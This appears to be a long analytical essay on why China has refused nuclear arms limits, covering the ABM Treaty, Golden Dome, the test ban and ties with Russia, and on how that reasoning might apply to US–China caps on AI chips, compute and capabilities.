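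China got this protection without accepting any limits on its own missiles or defences. The treaty made China safer by banning a nationwide defence, but China was also somewhat lucky that the United States chose not to keep even the one site it was allowed. At four shots per warhead, the 100 interceptors permitted there could have stopped 25 warheads, more than China could have sent from its twenty or so long-range missiles in the mid-1990s.

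Chinese diplomats later defended the treaty openly, and in 1999 China joined Russia and Belarus in sponsoring a United Nations resolution in favour of preserving it. But China was not a party to the treaty and could do little when George W. Bush announced in December 2001 that the United States would withdraw. The withdrawal took effect six months later, and the United States installed the first of its present interceptors in silos in Alaska in 2004.

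War on the Rocks' *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous* argues that the withdrawal gave Russia and China a powerful incentive to speed up work on weapons that could evade or penetrate missile defences. This is plausible, but China was already developing mobile missiles in the 1990s, and its warhead numbers grew slowly for well over a decade after 2002. The withdrawal also gives China a reason to distrust any future treaty. If China limited its warheads in return for limits on American defences, a later American president could leave the treaty at short notice, and China might need years to build the warheads it had given up.

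### Golden Dome

The United States is now planning a much larger defence. In January 2025 Trump ordered a system to protect the country from missile attacks by "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries", first called Iron Dome for America and later Golden Dome. Guo Xiaobing, who directs an arms control centre at a Chinese state think tank, noted that the United States had never before said publicly that its strategic missile defences were aimed at equal or near-equal rivals. The Brookings expert says the Chinese saw this as a public abandonment of strategic stability.

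According to War on the Rocks, the plan includes defences on land, at sea and in space, and ways to destroy missiles before launch. It could therefore reduce the share of China's force that survives and stop more of the warheads that China launches. Interceptors in orbit would try to hit missiles in the first few minutes of flight, before they release their warheads and decoys. China has put several warheads on some of its silo-based missiles to get through American defences, but a single early hit on one of these missiles would destroy all its warheads.

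The Pentagon has so far described a more modest system. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said in September 2026 that the first stage, due by 2028, would use existing technology against attacks by rogue states and surprise attacks on American leaders. The second stage, due by 2035, would rely on new technology such as directed energy. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system able to carry out Trump's full order would cost $1.2 trillion over twenty years. Twelve contractors have passed ground tests for the space-based interceptors, but flight tests will not begin until 2027. The Senate majority leader doubts that Congress will approve the extra money Trump wants for that year.

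The narrower first stage is unlikely to reassure Chinese planners. A surprise attack on American leaders and China's retaliation after a first strike might each involve only a few missiles, so defences designed to stop the surprise attack could also be useful against the retaliation.

Chinese officials have criticised Golden Dome since it began. In February 2025 Wu Qian, a defence ministry spokesman, said America did not need an "Iron Dome" and should break through the "Iron Curtain" around its own thinking, according to Air University (2025). In May Mao Ning accused the United States of being "obsessed with seeking absolute security for itself", CBS News reported. This is a standard Chinese complaint, and CSIS's *Golden Dome for America* explains "absolute security" as seeking a security advantage without regard to the concerns of others. *China, Russia Sharpen 'Golden Dome' Missile Defense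 Critique* (Liang, 2025) reports that China and Russia went further in a joint statement that month, alleging that the United States wanted a first-strike capability and that this created "hardly surmountable obstacles" to nuclear arms control. In May 2026 the two countries again accused Golden Dome of threatening strategic stability, according to The Standard's *Russia and China scold the United States over Golden Dome plans* (2026).

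Golden Dome gives Chinese officials a better argument for continuing to refuse limits on their arsenal. It cannot be why China first refused or why it built its silo fields, because China turned down three-way talks in 2019 and 2020 and satellites photographed the silo fields in 2021, before Golden Dome was announced. CSIS expects China to respond to Golden Dome mostly by intensifying programmes it already has, including the expansion of its arsenal.

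Chinese planners have a reason to build early even if they think Golden Dome will probably fail, as many experts expect. Missiles and silos take years to build, so planners who wait to see whether the second stage works may be too late to respond. A summary of Guo's argument on China-US Focus calls the project technically meaningless but also warns that it could lead the world into conflict. War on the Rocks sees no prospect of an effective defence against long-range missiles for the foreseeable future, but expects rivals to respond to what the system might become. Brookings' *The right dome for America* (2026) likewise warns that Golden Dome could cause an arms race without providing the promised protection.

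The *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (Xinhua, 2026), which Xi, Putin and Trump issued in Shenzhen in November 2026, does not mention missile defence or inspection.

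## Do the treaties China joined and its growing arsenal fit this explanation?

China's objections to numerical limits, foreign inspectors and missile defence all start from the weakness of its nuclear force. If that weakness explains its refusals, China should have been willing to join treaties that did not make its missiles easier to destroy, and its officials should become more willing to discuss numbers as the force becomes less vulnerable. The treaties China joined in the 1990s mostly fit this explanation, but events during the build-up fit less well.

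### Treaties that cost China little

China joined the NPT in 1992. It signed the Chemical Weapons Convention on the first possible day in 1993 and ratified it in 1997. In September 1996 it signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, but has never ratified it. Gill and Medeiros note in their 2000 study, *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*, that China had attacked all three treaties for years before joining them. Its earlier agreements, such as those on outer space, the seabed and Antarctica, had put no real limit on its arsenal.

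The NPT did not limit China's arsenal either. It lets five countries, including China, keep nuclear weapons, but they may not help other countries get them and must pursue negotiations on ending the arms race. China refused to sign in 1968 because it thought the treaty discriminated against developing countries, even though it would have been one of the five allowed to keep their weapons.

Gallagher gives several reasons why China later changed its mind. The United States had made membership a condition for fully carrying out a nuclear cooperation agreement signed in 1985, and China's nuclear industry was eager to join. Many developing countries had signed by then, and Chinese officials had begun to worry about the spread of nuclear weapons, particularly to India. But Gallagher thinks the economic benefits would not have been enough without changes in the superpowers' own policies. In 1987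 the superpowers had agreed to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles, and in 1991 they agreed to large cuts in long-range weapons.

The Chemical Weapons Convention required more of China, because it gives foreign inspectors intrusive access. But it bans the same weapons for every member, and China's plans to retaliate against a nuclear attack did not include chemical weapons. Of the three treaties, only the test ban restricted China's nuclear force, so it is the best evidence of why China accepts a limit.

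### Negotiating the test ban

China sacrificed little at first by supporting a test ban. In 1986, after Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev paused Soviet tests, China gave up testing in the atmosphere and joined technical discussions about verifying a ban. The United States was not prepared to negotiate one at the time, so China could look peaceful without expecting talks to start soon. In 1992, Congress ordered a pause in American testing and told the next administration to seek a treaty by 1996.

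China was in the middle of a series of underground tests, which it needed partly to develop smaller warheads for its new mobile missiles. According to Gallagher, its weapons designers also needed to add modern safety features, and China was considering whether it would eventually have to put several warheads on one missile. A test ban could therefore reduce the number of warheads China could land in a second strike, even though it didn't limit how many China owned.

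The negotiations ran from January 1994 to August 1996 at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which works by consensus, so China could have blocked an agreement. It asked for a mutual no-first-use pledge among the nuclear powers, an exemption for "peaceful" nuclear explosions for economic development, and the inclusion of satellites in the treaty's monitoring system. The United States thought the satellites needlessly expensive because it already had its own, but China and most other countries would have to rely on the international system for evidence. China also wanted to make on-site inspections harder to start because it feared powerful countries would use them for spying.

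Gill and Medeiros suspect that some of these demands were partly a way to gain time. The exemption for peaceful explosions could have let the military keep testing, and arguing about it delayed the treaty. China carried out six tests between June 1994 and July 1996, about twice its usual rate. It had never before tested in July or August, which suggests its scientists were in a hurry.

Foreign pressure on China to stop testing grew as they worked. The Soviet Union, Britain and the United States had carried out their last tests between 1990 and 1992, and after France stopped in January 1996, China was the only country still testing. Japan suspended grant aid to China after a Chinese test in May 1995. In Central Asia, which is near the test site, protesters gathered at Chinese embassies and three governments complained formally.

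China tested again on 8 June 1996. In its *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (1996), issued that day, the government announced that it would carry out one more test before September, to ensure the safety of its weapons, and then stop. Shortly afterwards it made several major concessions in Geneva. It dropped the exemption for peaceful explosions and no longer tied the treaty to a no-first-use agreement. It also compromised on inspections, agreeing that a country could request one based on evidence from its own satellites.

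China carried out its last nuclear test on 29 July and halted testing from the next day. In announcing the halt, it appealed to other countries to cut their nuclear arsenals drastically, give up first use, bring home nuclear weapons stationed abroad and refrain from building destabilising missile defences, but it did not make the halt conditional on any of these steps. By contrast, when the United States asks China to discuss numbers of weapons, Chinese officials treat American cuts as a condition.

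### What China gained and lost

Chinese weapons experts thought the test ban hurt their country more than the other nuclear powers. China had less test data than the superpowers, fewer experienced designers, and weaker computers for simulating explosions. Without more tests, its scientists would find it harder to be sure that old warheads still worked or to design new ones small enough for a missile to carry several. Gallagher quotes an assessment that the ban would halt or at least slow the development of essentially new weapons.

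The sacrifice may have been smaller than these experts suggested. In 1999 the Chinese government claimed that it had mastered miniaturising nuclear weapons in the 1970s and 1980s. If true, Gill and Medeiros say, this would have made it easier for the leaders to sign. But the government was responding to the Cox Report's accusation of theft, so it had a reason to exaggerate how early its own scientists had succeeded.

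In return, China escaped its isolation and improved its relations with Japan. Late in 1996 the two countries began negotiating Japanese loans worth about $5.3 billion, and in March 1997 Japan said it would restore the grants. China's military gains were smaller than it had hoped. China wanted international pressure to make India sign the treaty, but India and Pakistan both tested weapons in 1998. It also hoped to work with American scientists on maintaining weapons without testing them, but opposition in Congress prevented this.

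In 1999 the US Senate voted against ratifying the treaty. China has said it will ratify as soon as the United States does. Ratification by both countries would still not bring the treaty into force, because China and many other countries had insisted during the negotiations that India, Pakistan and Israel must ratify too. China thus accepted a limit on its weapons without getting a binding treaty in return. Gallagher wrote in 2019 that China had kept its moratorium even though it soon had more reason to test again.

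American officials now allege that China carried out a nuclear explosion equivalent to ten tons of conventional explosive in June 2020. The Arms Control Association says this would violate the test ban treaty if confirmed. The same officials call the treaty unverifiable. CNN reported in October 2026 that China had proposed exchanging visits to nuclear weapons laboratories, but senior Chinese officials told the association they had not. If the allegation is true, China's record of keeping to the ban is weaker evidence of restraint, although China still gave up large tests in 1996.

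### Why China signed

Gill and Medeiros think foreign pressure and an argument inside the Chinese government best explain the decision. The armed forces and weapons scientists did not oppose a ban in principle, but said China was "not technically ready" for one. The foreign ministry argued that China's image as a responsible great power was at stake, and that a ban would help stop the spread of nuclear weapons and encourage the United States and Russia to disarm. The leaders sided with the foreign ministry, though on grounds of national interest. In October 1993 the government had already called for a treaty by 1996, so the leaders may have decided in principle quite early.

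A second explanation for why China signed the test ban treaty is its growing number of arms control experts. As China took part in more international talks, it needed people who understood the subject and could deal with foreign scientists and diplomats. Some of them worked for the military, including Zou Yunhua, an officer in the Geneva delegation who wrote in 1994 that a test ban was inevitable. But the foreign ministry set up its arms control department only in 1997, the year after China signed. Experts may have made signing easier, but it is hard to show that they changed the leaders' minds.

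The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston had studied these experts and still expected China to put its own military interests first. Using evidence up to the autumn of 1995, he predicted that China would cooperate enough to improve its image but would not accept a complete test ban in 1996 if this would constrain its nuclear force. China did sign, and Gallagher treats Johnston's mistake as evidence against the claim that China merely free-rides on other countries' arms control. This is partly fair, but China had by then completed the tests it needed most, so it gave up less by signing than it would have a year or two earlier.

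According to Gallagher, the United States and Russia had essentially met China's 1982 terms, and Chinese officials thought the superpowers were coming to accept China's ideas. That explains why China might have felt obliged to respond, but not why it responded only by giving up nuclear tests, because the 1982 plan also promised that China would join talks on cuts. According to Gill and Medeiros, Chinese officials had replaced that plan's condition of 50 percent cuts with a demand for "drastic" or "substantial" cuts by 1988, before either superpower had halved its arsenal.

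Wu argues that Chinese arms control policy protects military modernisation, but the test ban only partly fits this argument. It explains the hurried tests and slow bargaining, but not the final decision, because Wu also says the treaty held China's weapons at a low technical level. The leaders overruled the people whose job was to modernise the force. Gill and Medeiros explain the timing better, since China stopped testing when it was the only country still doing so and delay was costing it money and losing it goodwill.

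### What separates accepted limits from refused ones

The table compares the three treaties with the numerical limits China has refused.

| Limit | Effect on China's nuclear force | Rule for the United States | What inspectors could visit in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | None on its size | Same duties as China | No missile bases |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | None | Same ban | Chemical facilities |
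| Test ban | Slower development of warheads | Same ban | Sites of suspected explosions |
| Ceiling on warheads or missiles | No growth above the ceiling | Same ceiling | Probably missile bases |

China could join all three treaties and still add warheads and hide its missiles. An inspector at the site of a suspected explosion might learn something about Chinese warheads, but little about where the missiles are. A ceiling would restrict how many warheads China could add, and the inspections needed to check it could make the missiles harder to hide. Joining the treaties but refusing a ceiling is roughly what we would expect from the retaliation formula.

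Applying the same rule to every country is not enough to make a limit acceptable, since an equal ceiling would also do that and would probably require much more of the United States. China accepted bans on whole activities, which did not permit any country a larger stockpile than another. The test ban still let the United States keep what it had learned from earlier tests, and China accepted this inequality even though it had to cut its own planned tests short.

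China was also under much more pressure to join the test ban than it is to accept a ceiling. Many non-nuclear countries wanted the ban, and China had long claimed to speak for them. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti reports that Mao Ning described America's special duty to disarm as the common view of the international community. She is an interested party, but as long as many governments agree with her, China loses little by refusing a ceiling.

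Despite its distrust of the United States, China has also made concessions directly to Washington when they did not affect its own nuclear force. In October 1997 it gave the United States a confidential written assurance that it would provide no new nuclear assistance to Iran. The Clinton administration wanted this assurance before it would put the 1985 nuclear cooperation agreement into effect. Chinese officials later implied that they had kept the option of resuming nuclear exports to Iran, so the assurance may have been weaker than the Americans thought.

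### Has a larger force made China readier to talk?

China's arsenal grew from about 290 warheads in 2019 to 620 in January 2026. At the illustrative survival and reliability rates used earlier, the number that would land in a second strike rose from about 23 to about 50. Chinese officials still say much the same thing about numerical limits. They turned down three-way talks in 2019 and 2020, and again in October 2026.

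The Chinese embassy in Washington sounded more willing at a press briefing on 15 October 2026, three weeks after Xi's state visit to the United States. It said China was open to arms control consultations with the United States. According to the Russian state news agency Sputnik, the embassy said what mattered most was for the United States to respect China's key interests and create the conditions for resuming them.

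The next day the foreign ministry called it unfair and unreasonable to demand that China join disarmament talks. The two statements do not necessarily conflict, because the embassy was talking about consultations with the United States, like those of November 2023, while the ministry was talking about three-way negotiations to reduce weapons. China could hold consultations without agreeing to negotiations. The embassy's conditions also concerned American behaviour towards China in general, and did not mention how many warheads the United States should give up.

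China has moved further on reducing the risk of war, through steps that don't limit anyone's arsenal. During Xi's visit in September, he and Trump agreed that their armed forces would sign a memorandum on preventing crises and communicating during them, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant. In November former American officials met Chinese counterparts in Beijing to discuss accidental, mistaken or unauthorised nuclear use, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *NTI-Led Delegation Advances U.S.-China Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue in Beijing* (2026). A week later, in Shenzhen, China agreed to the three-way dialogue on nuclear risks.

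These steps partly support Wu's idea that China may learn to value risk reduction. In his view, Chinese strategists must first believe that their force can survive a first strike. China would then be willing to hold talks about conduct, and perhaps later about numbers. China's actions in late 2026 fit that order, but relations with the United States were improving at the same time, so the larger force may not have been the reason.

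Chinese officials can also reply that the force is still not secure, because as the United States plans Golden Dome and improves its surveillance, China may need more warheads to get the same number through. This could be true, but it makes the doctrinal explanation very hard to disprove, since there will always be a new American technology to worry about. Testing the explanation requires looking at what China refuses when its missiles are not at risk.

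### Different rules for Russia

Russia has more usable warheads than the United States and shares a long border with China. Fighting on that border led to Soviet nuclear threats in 1969. If China avoided agreements only because its force was small, it should be nearly as reluctant to make them with Russia as with the United States.

China has gone much further with Russia. Gallagher describes an agreement to prevent dangerous military activities, which includes safeguards against accidental missile launches and rules to keep ships and aircraft from straying too close to the other side's territory. The two countries have also promised not to use nuclear weapons first against each other and notify each other of missile launches.

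China refuses to be obliged to give the United States such notices, but it gave them voluntarily before missile tests over the Pacific in 2024 and 2026. ECFR takes this as a sign that China sees some value in them. If notifying Moscow does not endanger Chinese missiles, notifying Washington is unlikely to.

The United States is partly responsible for the difference, since it has refused the mutual no-first-use pledge that Russia accepted. China and the United States have also made a few agreements of this kind, including one in 1998 to set up a presidential hotline. But the size of China's force cannot explain why it gives Russia a commitment that it denies to the United States, when both are large nuclear powers. China's political relations with each country explain this better.

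China has not agreed to numerical limits even with Russia. ECFR notes that Britain and France have been reluctant to join arms control talks outside the existing meetings of the five nuclear powers, mainly because their arsenals are smaller than the American and Russian ones. Neither has promised not to use nuclear weapons first, and both are American allies, so a small arsenal can be reason enough to avoid limits. However, both voluntarily announce missile launches through the international code that China has declined to join.

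### Politics, secrecy and a crisis China never had

Tong Zhao, a Chinese nuclear policy expert at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks analysts pay too little attention to China's domestic politics. In *Political drivers of China's nuclear buildup*, Zhao (2024) says the arsenal is growing partly because of significant changes in how Chinese leaders make decisions, as well as what they see happening abroad. If he is right, making the force safer might not end either the build-up or China's refusals of arms control.

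Changes in official language support him. Zhao (2024), in *Chinese Nuclear Policy*, notes that China used to call its force "lean and effective" but by 2021 was describing a "high-level" system of strategic deterrence. The armed forces' newspaper has also cited great-power status as a reason to build up. Niu recalls that open debate over restraint had died out by about 2020. In 1996 the foreign ministry could argue for restraint and win, but restraint would be less likely to win if nobody in government argued for it.

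These political changes came too late to explain why China refused limits during the decades when its arsenal was small and growing slowly, but they may explain why it still refuses now that its arsenal is larger. They are also hard to separate from fear of American weapons, since leaders who worry about American intentions may want both more missiles and less debate.

Zhao also stresses relations with the United States. In *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (2024), he reports that Chinese officials say increasingly clearly that the two countries should stabilise their political relationship before they take on nuclear issues. The embassy took much the same position two years later. This position fits how China has treated contacts in the past. In 1999 it suspended talks between the two armed forces after American aircraft bombed its embassy in Belgrade. After the 2023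 consultations, it cited American arms sales to Taiwan as its reason for not meeting again, although those sales did not make Chinese missiles easier to find.

China also has practical reasons for its distrust. Gallagher argues that Chinese officials learned from the test ban and the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty that the United States was an unreliable partner, because the Senate can reject a treaty and a new president can abandon one. That is a good reason to be careful about permanent limits, but a weaker reason to avoid a hotline or a meeting, since China would give up little if the Americans later lost interest.

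Habits of military secrecy explain some refusals, but China has changed these habits when it wanted something. Gill and Medeiros describe how China's Asian neighbours and the United States pressed it in the 1990s to publish more about its armed forces. China responded with its first arms control white paper in 1995, and military officers led the drafting of a broader defence paper in 1998. Neither contained much new information. China also reported its arms imports and exports to a United Nations register for several years. The armed forces had accepted this openness, but China stopped reporting because of a political dispute with the United States, which had listed its own arms sales to Taiwan.

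Chris McGuire, a former American national security official, offers the simpler explanation that China never had its own Cuban Missile Crisis. In 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war and discovered how easily a mistake could have started it. They set up a hotline the following year. Gallagher similarly argues that Chinese leaders have less experience of the misunderstandings and near-misses of a nuclear crisis because they have not used nuclear threats to bargain. Chinese military thinkers have also traditionally believed that skilled commanders can control how a war develops.

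This helps explain why Chinese officials show so little interest in hotlines with the United States. But China did face a nuclear crisis in 1969, when it had a few weapons and the Soviet Union had thousands. It could reasonably have learned that weakness invites threats, whereas the superpowers learned from the Cuban crisis in 1962 that even a strong country could blunder into war. McGuire's explanation is less useful for limits on the number of weapons. The superpowers kept building for years after the Cuban crisis and did not agree on missile numbers until 1972, when the Soviet Union had caught up.

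### How much the doctrine explains

The doctrine is one of several reasons China has refused arms control, and it explains some refusals much better than others. It helped keep China's arsenal small, and a country with a small arsenal has good reasons to reject a low ceiling or inspections of its missile bases. Those reasons were strong in the 1980s and 1990s and are weaker now that China has 620 warheads, but they would still apply to a treaty that froze its force and left American missile defence unrestricted.

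The doctrine explains much less about why Chinese officials refuse to talk. A meeting does not oblige China to accept a ceiling or reveal where its missiles are. When officials cite their smaller arsenal as a reason not to meet, they are mostly using the doctrine as a justification. Distrust of the United States and anger over Taiwan are more likely causes, especially since China has suspended contacts when relations worsened and resumed them when relations improved.

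The United States could make an offer to learn how much of China's refusal to accept numerical limits is still about vulnerability. ECFR suggests a voluntary three-way promise to stay below New START's old limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. China would probably not have to give up any launchers or admit inspectors, although ECFR warns that an agreement without verification could become unstable. If China rejected even this offer, the danger of exposing its missiles could hardly be the reason, though it might still fear that it would one day need more than 700 to overcome Golden Dome.

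The next large American arms sale to Taiwan will test Wu's more hopeful idea. If Chinese officials keep attending the new risk talks despite the sale, they will have begun to value the talks for their own sake. If they suspend the talks, as they did after 2023, the larger arsenal will have changed little about how China uses arms control.

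## Which parts of the reasoning apply to limits on AI

An AI cap is any agreed limit on the capability of AI systems or on the computing power (compute) that developers use to build and run them. Governments could limit the compute used in a single training run, the long calculation that produces a new model. They could limit each country's total number of advanced chips, or ban defined capabilities, such as the ability to guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. They could also agree to a pause, during which nobody trains a system more powerful than existing ones.

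China has fewer AI chips than the United States and weaker models, so it would again enter any negotiation as the weaker party. Specialists disagree about whether it would refuse an AI cap, as it has refused nuclear ceilings, or push for one.

### Two opposite predictions

In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, McGuire argued that the Chinese government would see any limit on its AI as a form of arms control, and he expected it to refuse. He put China eight months behind the United States and said it believed it could close the gap. As long as it believed that, he thought it was extremely unlikely to accept a limit that would stop it from catching up. He also thought China did not yet fear American punishment for breaking an agreement.

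Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy expert at the Carnegie Endowment, gives a historical reason for the same reluctance. The Economist's *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma* (2026) reports his view that Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior country. They remember the "unequal treaties" that foreign powers imposed on China in the 19th century, and are wary of deals that might slow China's development or lock it into second-tier status. Those treaties restricted the tariffs China could charge, so the memory includes foreign limits on its economy as well as the loss of territory.

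*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026), a paper for the National Institute for Public Policy in the United States, starts from the same Chinese weakness and reaches the opposite conclusion. Dodge and Hochberg say China strongly prefers international limits on AI because it gains if everyone else slows down while it speeds up. They write that China "intends to cheat". In their view, the United States would enforce a treaty against its own companies, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that nobody in China obeyed it.

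Their evidence for the accusation is indirect. They say China has accepted the benefits of trade agreements while using state power to avoid the obligations. They compare it to Germany after the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union during the Cold War, both of which broke arms control agreements. They also mention that in November 2025 Anthropic, an American AI company, accused a Chinese state-sponsored group of using its Claude model for espionage, a few months after China's premier proposed a world organisation for AI.

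None of this shows that China plans to break an AI agreement. Dodge and Hochberg cite no Chinese document or official saying so, and they do not examine how China has behaved under the weapons treaties it joined. Its halt to nuclear testing would be more relevant, although that record is disputed because of the American allegation about June 2020. Versailles is also an awkward precedent for them, because the victors imposed it on Germany. It suggests that a country that considers a treaty unequal will be tempted to break it, which is a reason to worry about the kind of agreement Zhao describes.

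The two predictions conflict less than they seem to. McGuire discusses limits that China would have to obey, while Dodge and Hochberg discuss limits that they expect to bind only the United States. China could consistently refuse limits on itself while campaigning for limits on others, as it did with its 1982 plan for cuts by the superpowers.

### Three limits applied to AI chips

Whether a cap would hold China back depends largely on the cap's form. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million. The table applies the same kinds of limit to these chips that were applied to warheads earlier.

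| Limit | China (millions) | United States (millions) | American chips for each Chinese one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 4.6 | 14.3 | 3.1 |
| Both cut by half | 2.3 | 7.15 | 3.1 |
| Equal ceiling of 10 million | 4.6, with room for 5.4 more | 10 | 2.2, falling to 1 if China builds up to the ceiling |
| Equal ceiling of 4.6 million | 4.6 | 4.6 | 1 |

A freeze would make the American advantage of about 3 to 1 permanent. An equal ceiling at the Chinese level would require the United States to give up 9.7 million chips, about two-thirds of its total, and China to give up none. McGuire's prediction fits a freeze well, and Dodge and Hochberg's prediction fits a low equal ceiling.

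These figures are rough. CSIS made the projection before the year was over. One of its headings lists 4.8 million chips for China, but the components under it add up to about 4.6 million. The projection also leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Chip counts also understate the gap between the United States and China, because China relies more on weaker chips. 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, reports that China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimates that since 2022 about 72 percent of the world's new AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, a ratio of about 7 to 1. A freeze on compute would therefore leave China further behind than the chip count suggests, and an equal ceiling at China's level would require the United States to give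 up about 86 percent of its compute.

An equal ceiling on the number of chips might not give the two countries equal computing power. Heffernan, in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*, cites an Epoch AI estimate that Nvidia's B300 has roughly seven times the raw arithmetic performance of Huawei's Ascend 950 series. If the United States filled a quota of 4.6 million chips with B300s and China filled the same quota with Ascend 950s, the United States would have about seven times the computing power. Paul Nitze made a similar complaint about Soviet missiles, which were larger than American ones, but in this case the United States would have the advantage.

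A ceiling on single training runs could suit China better than a limit on total chips. CSIS argues that national totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips in one place for at least one laboratory to match the Americans. It thought China could already match the largest American training runs of the time, which used about 100,000 chips. A ceiling at that level would stop American companies from going further while still letting China reach it. CSIS expects that a leading model may need millions of chips by 2030, so an early ceiling would also keep the largest runs from growing beyond China's means.

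A pause in AI development could either freeze every developer at its present level or set an equal ceiling for all of them. A freeze would keep China behind for as long as it lasted. A ceiling at the level of today's best systems would stop American companies but let Chinese ones continue until they caught up. A Chinese government that feared permanent second place would reject a freeze and welcome an equal ceiling.

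Bans on dangerous capabilities most resemble the treaties China has joined, since they forbid the same thing to everyone and don't allow any country a larger share. McGuire accepts that China and the United States both have an interest in stopping the release of models that could help terrorists make biological weapons. But even a ban that applies to everyone could affect the two countries unequally. The Economist notes that Chinese developers mostly publish their models' weights, the numbers that make a model work, so that anyone can use them. A rule against publishing the weights of dangerous models would disrupt their business more than that of American companies that keep their weights private.

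### Would China gain by waiting?

Refusing a nuclear freeze in 2019 served China because its arsenal was growing faster than the American one. By the same reasoning, a freeze on compute would benefit China. Epoch AI's estimates, reproduced in Banyan Hill's investor newsletter *Chart of the Week*, put the American share of the world's new AI compute at 60 to 63 percent each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72 percent in 2025 and 78 percent in the first half of 2026. If China still gets about 10 percent, the United States is adding 7.8 times as much as China, compared with 7.2 times over the whole period, and China is falling slowly further behind.

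Forecasts differ about how long America's lead in computing power will last. America's treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expects his country to have 80 percent of the world's computing power by 2028, according to IANS's *US to have 80 per cent of global computing power by 2028* (2026), though he has an obvious interest in sounding confident. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that China's share will rise from about 11 percent to 15 percent by 2031, which on its other assumptions would leave the United States with about 69 percent, or 4.6 times China's share. But it measures the current share by electricity consumption, which overstates China's position because Chinese chips need more power for the same work.

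Heffernan thinks energy will decide the contest, and points out that China added more than eight times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2025. He also cites an Epoch AI forecast that Huawei will stay three to four years behind Nvidia in chips until at least 2030. A Chinese planner could reasonably use the energy figure to argue for waiting and the chip forecast to argue for a freeze.

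The gap in models is harder to interpret. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, reports that the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, puts the American lead at about 6.5 months. Without distillation (training a model on the answers of a stronger one), the lead would be about 13 months. McGuire's eight-month figure came from a different estimate, so the two figures do not show that the gap has narrowed since the spring.

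A lead measured in months can be turned into a ratio. If capability doubles every T months and the leader is L months ahead, the leader is

2^(L ÷ T)

times as capable. McGuire says that models double in capability every four months, though he does not say how he measures this. The table uses his rate.

| American lead | Where the figure comes from | Ratio that a freeze would preserve |
|---|---|---|
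| 6.5 months | Institute for Progress, present lead | about 3 to 1 |
| 8 months | McGuire, spring 2026 | 4 to 1 |
| 13 months | Institute for Progress, without distillation | about 10 to 1 |
| 18 to 24 months | McGuire, if the United States tightens export controls | about 23 to 1 up to 64 to 1 |

If the American lead stays at 6.5 months, both countries are improving at the same rate, and a freeze would leave the ratio where it would have been anyway. If Chinese developers are catching up, a freeze would stop them before they finished. Going by the compute figures, China should want a freeze, but going by the model figures, it has much less reason to. Distillation helps explain the difference, because it lets Chinese developers benefit from American computing power. If American companies managed to prevent it, China would have more reason to accept a freeze.

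McGuire's own proposal relies on this kind of calculation. He wants the United States to tighten export controls until its lead is so large and dangerous that Beijing considers even modest limits on American AI worth having. Trump's envoy Marshall Billingslea tried something similar in 2020 when he threatened to outspend China on nuclear weapons. The threat is more believable for chips because the United States is adding them faster than China is.

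However, a United States with a two-year lead would have less reason to limit itself. A freeze cannot improve both countries' positions relative to each other. Both might still sign if each expected to lose ground without a freeze, the Americans because of Chinese power stations and the Chinese because of American chips. They might also sign if they feared something that would hurt both countries regardless of who was ahead, such as a terrorist with a biological weapon.

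In *The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain* (2026), Singer, of the Carnegie Endowment, argues that the American debate is stuck between people who want full treaties and people who think talks will achieve nothing until China is desperate. McGuire is close to the second group, though he supports a narrow dialogue on safety. Singer thinks the two countries can cooperate without trust. In his view, a grand bargain may be too ambitious, but agreeing only on what both can accept today could leave them with rules that the technology soon makes obsolete. He thinks doing nothing would be even worse.

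Any fixed number would also go out of date quickly. Juniewicz and You (2026) report in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. At that rate, it would grow more than tenfold in 31 months, the time taken to negotiate the nuclear test ban. A ceiling that looked generous when talks began could therefore require everyone to destroy chips by the time the talks ended. Kissinger and Allison (2023) wrote in *The Path to AI Arms Control* that AI was advancing too fast for the decades of negotiation that produced nuclear arms control.

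### No amount of AI is known to be enough

A country that wants nuclear weapons only for retaliation can stop building once enough of them would survive an attack, however many its rival has. CSIS compares AI to nuclear deterrence and writes that China "does not need to achieve parity". But it defines success as having at least one Chinese laboratory that can match the American ones, and the number of chips this takes rises whenever the Americans build something larger. CSIS expected the number to grow from about 100,000 to between 300,000 and 500,000, and later into the millions. China would therefore have to keep up with the largest American project, a kind of race that a retaliatory force allows a country to avoid. China may also be further from matching that project than CSIS hoped. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger has 7 percent of the capacity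 of the world's largest.

Some writers think there is no level of AI at which any country could safely stop. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues that the first country to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, would gain an almost permanent advantage. Each side would then be tempted to launch an unsafe system first. If this were true, almost any agreement that stopped the leader would be good for China. But the claim depends on how much one country could do with a short lead, which nobody knows.

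The Economist writes that Chinese experts tend to view AI mainly as a source of economic growth, "more nuclear power than nuclear weapon". If they are right, being half a year behind puts China at a commercial disadvantage but not in mortal danger, so China has less need for the protection of a cap.

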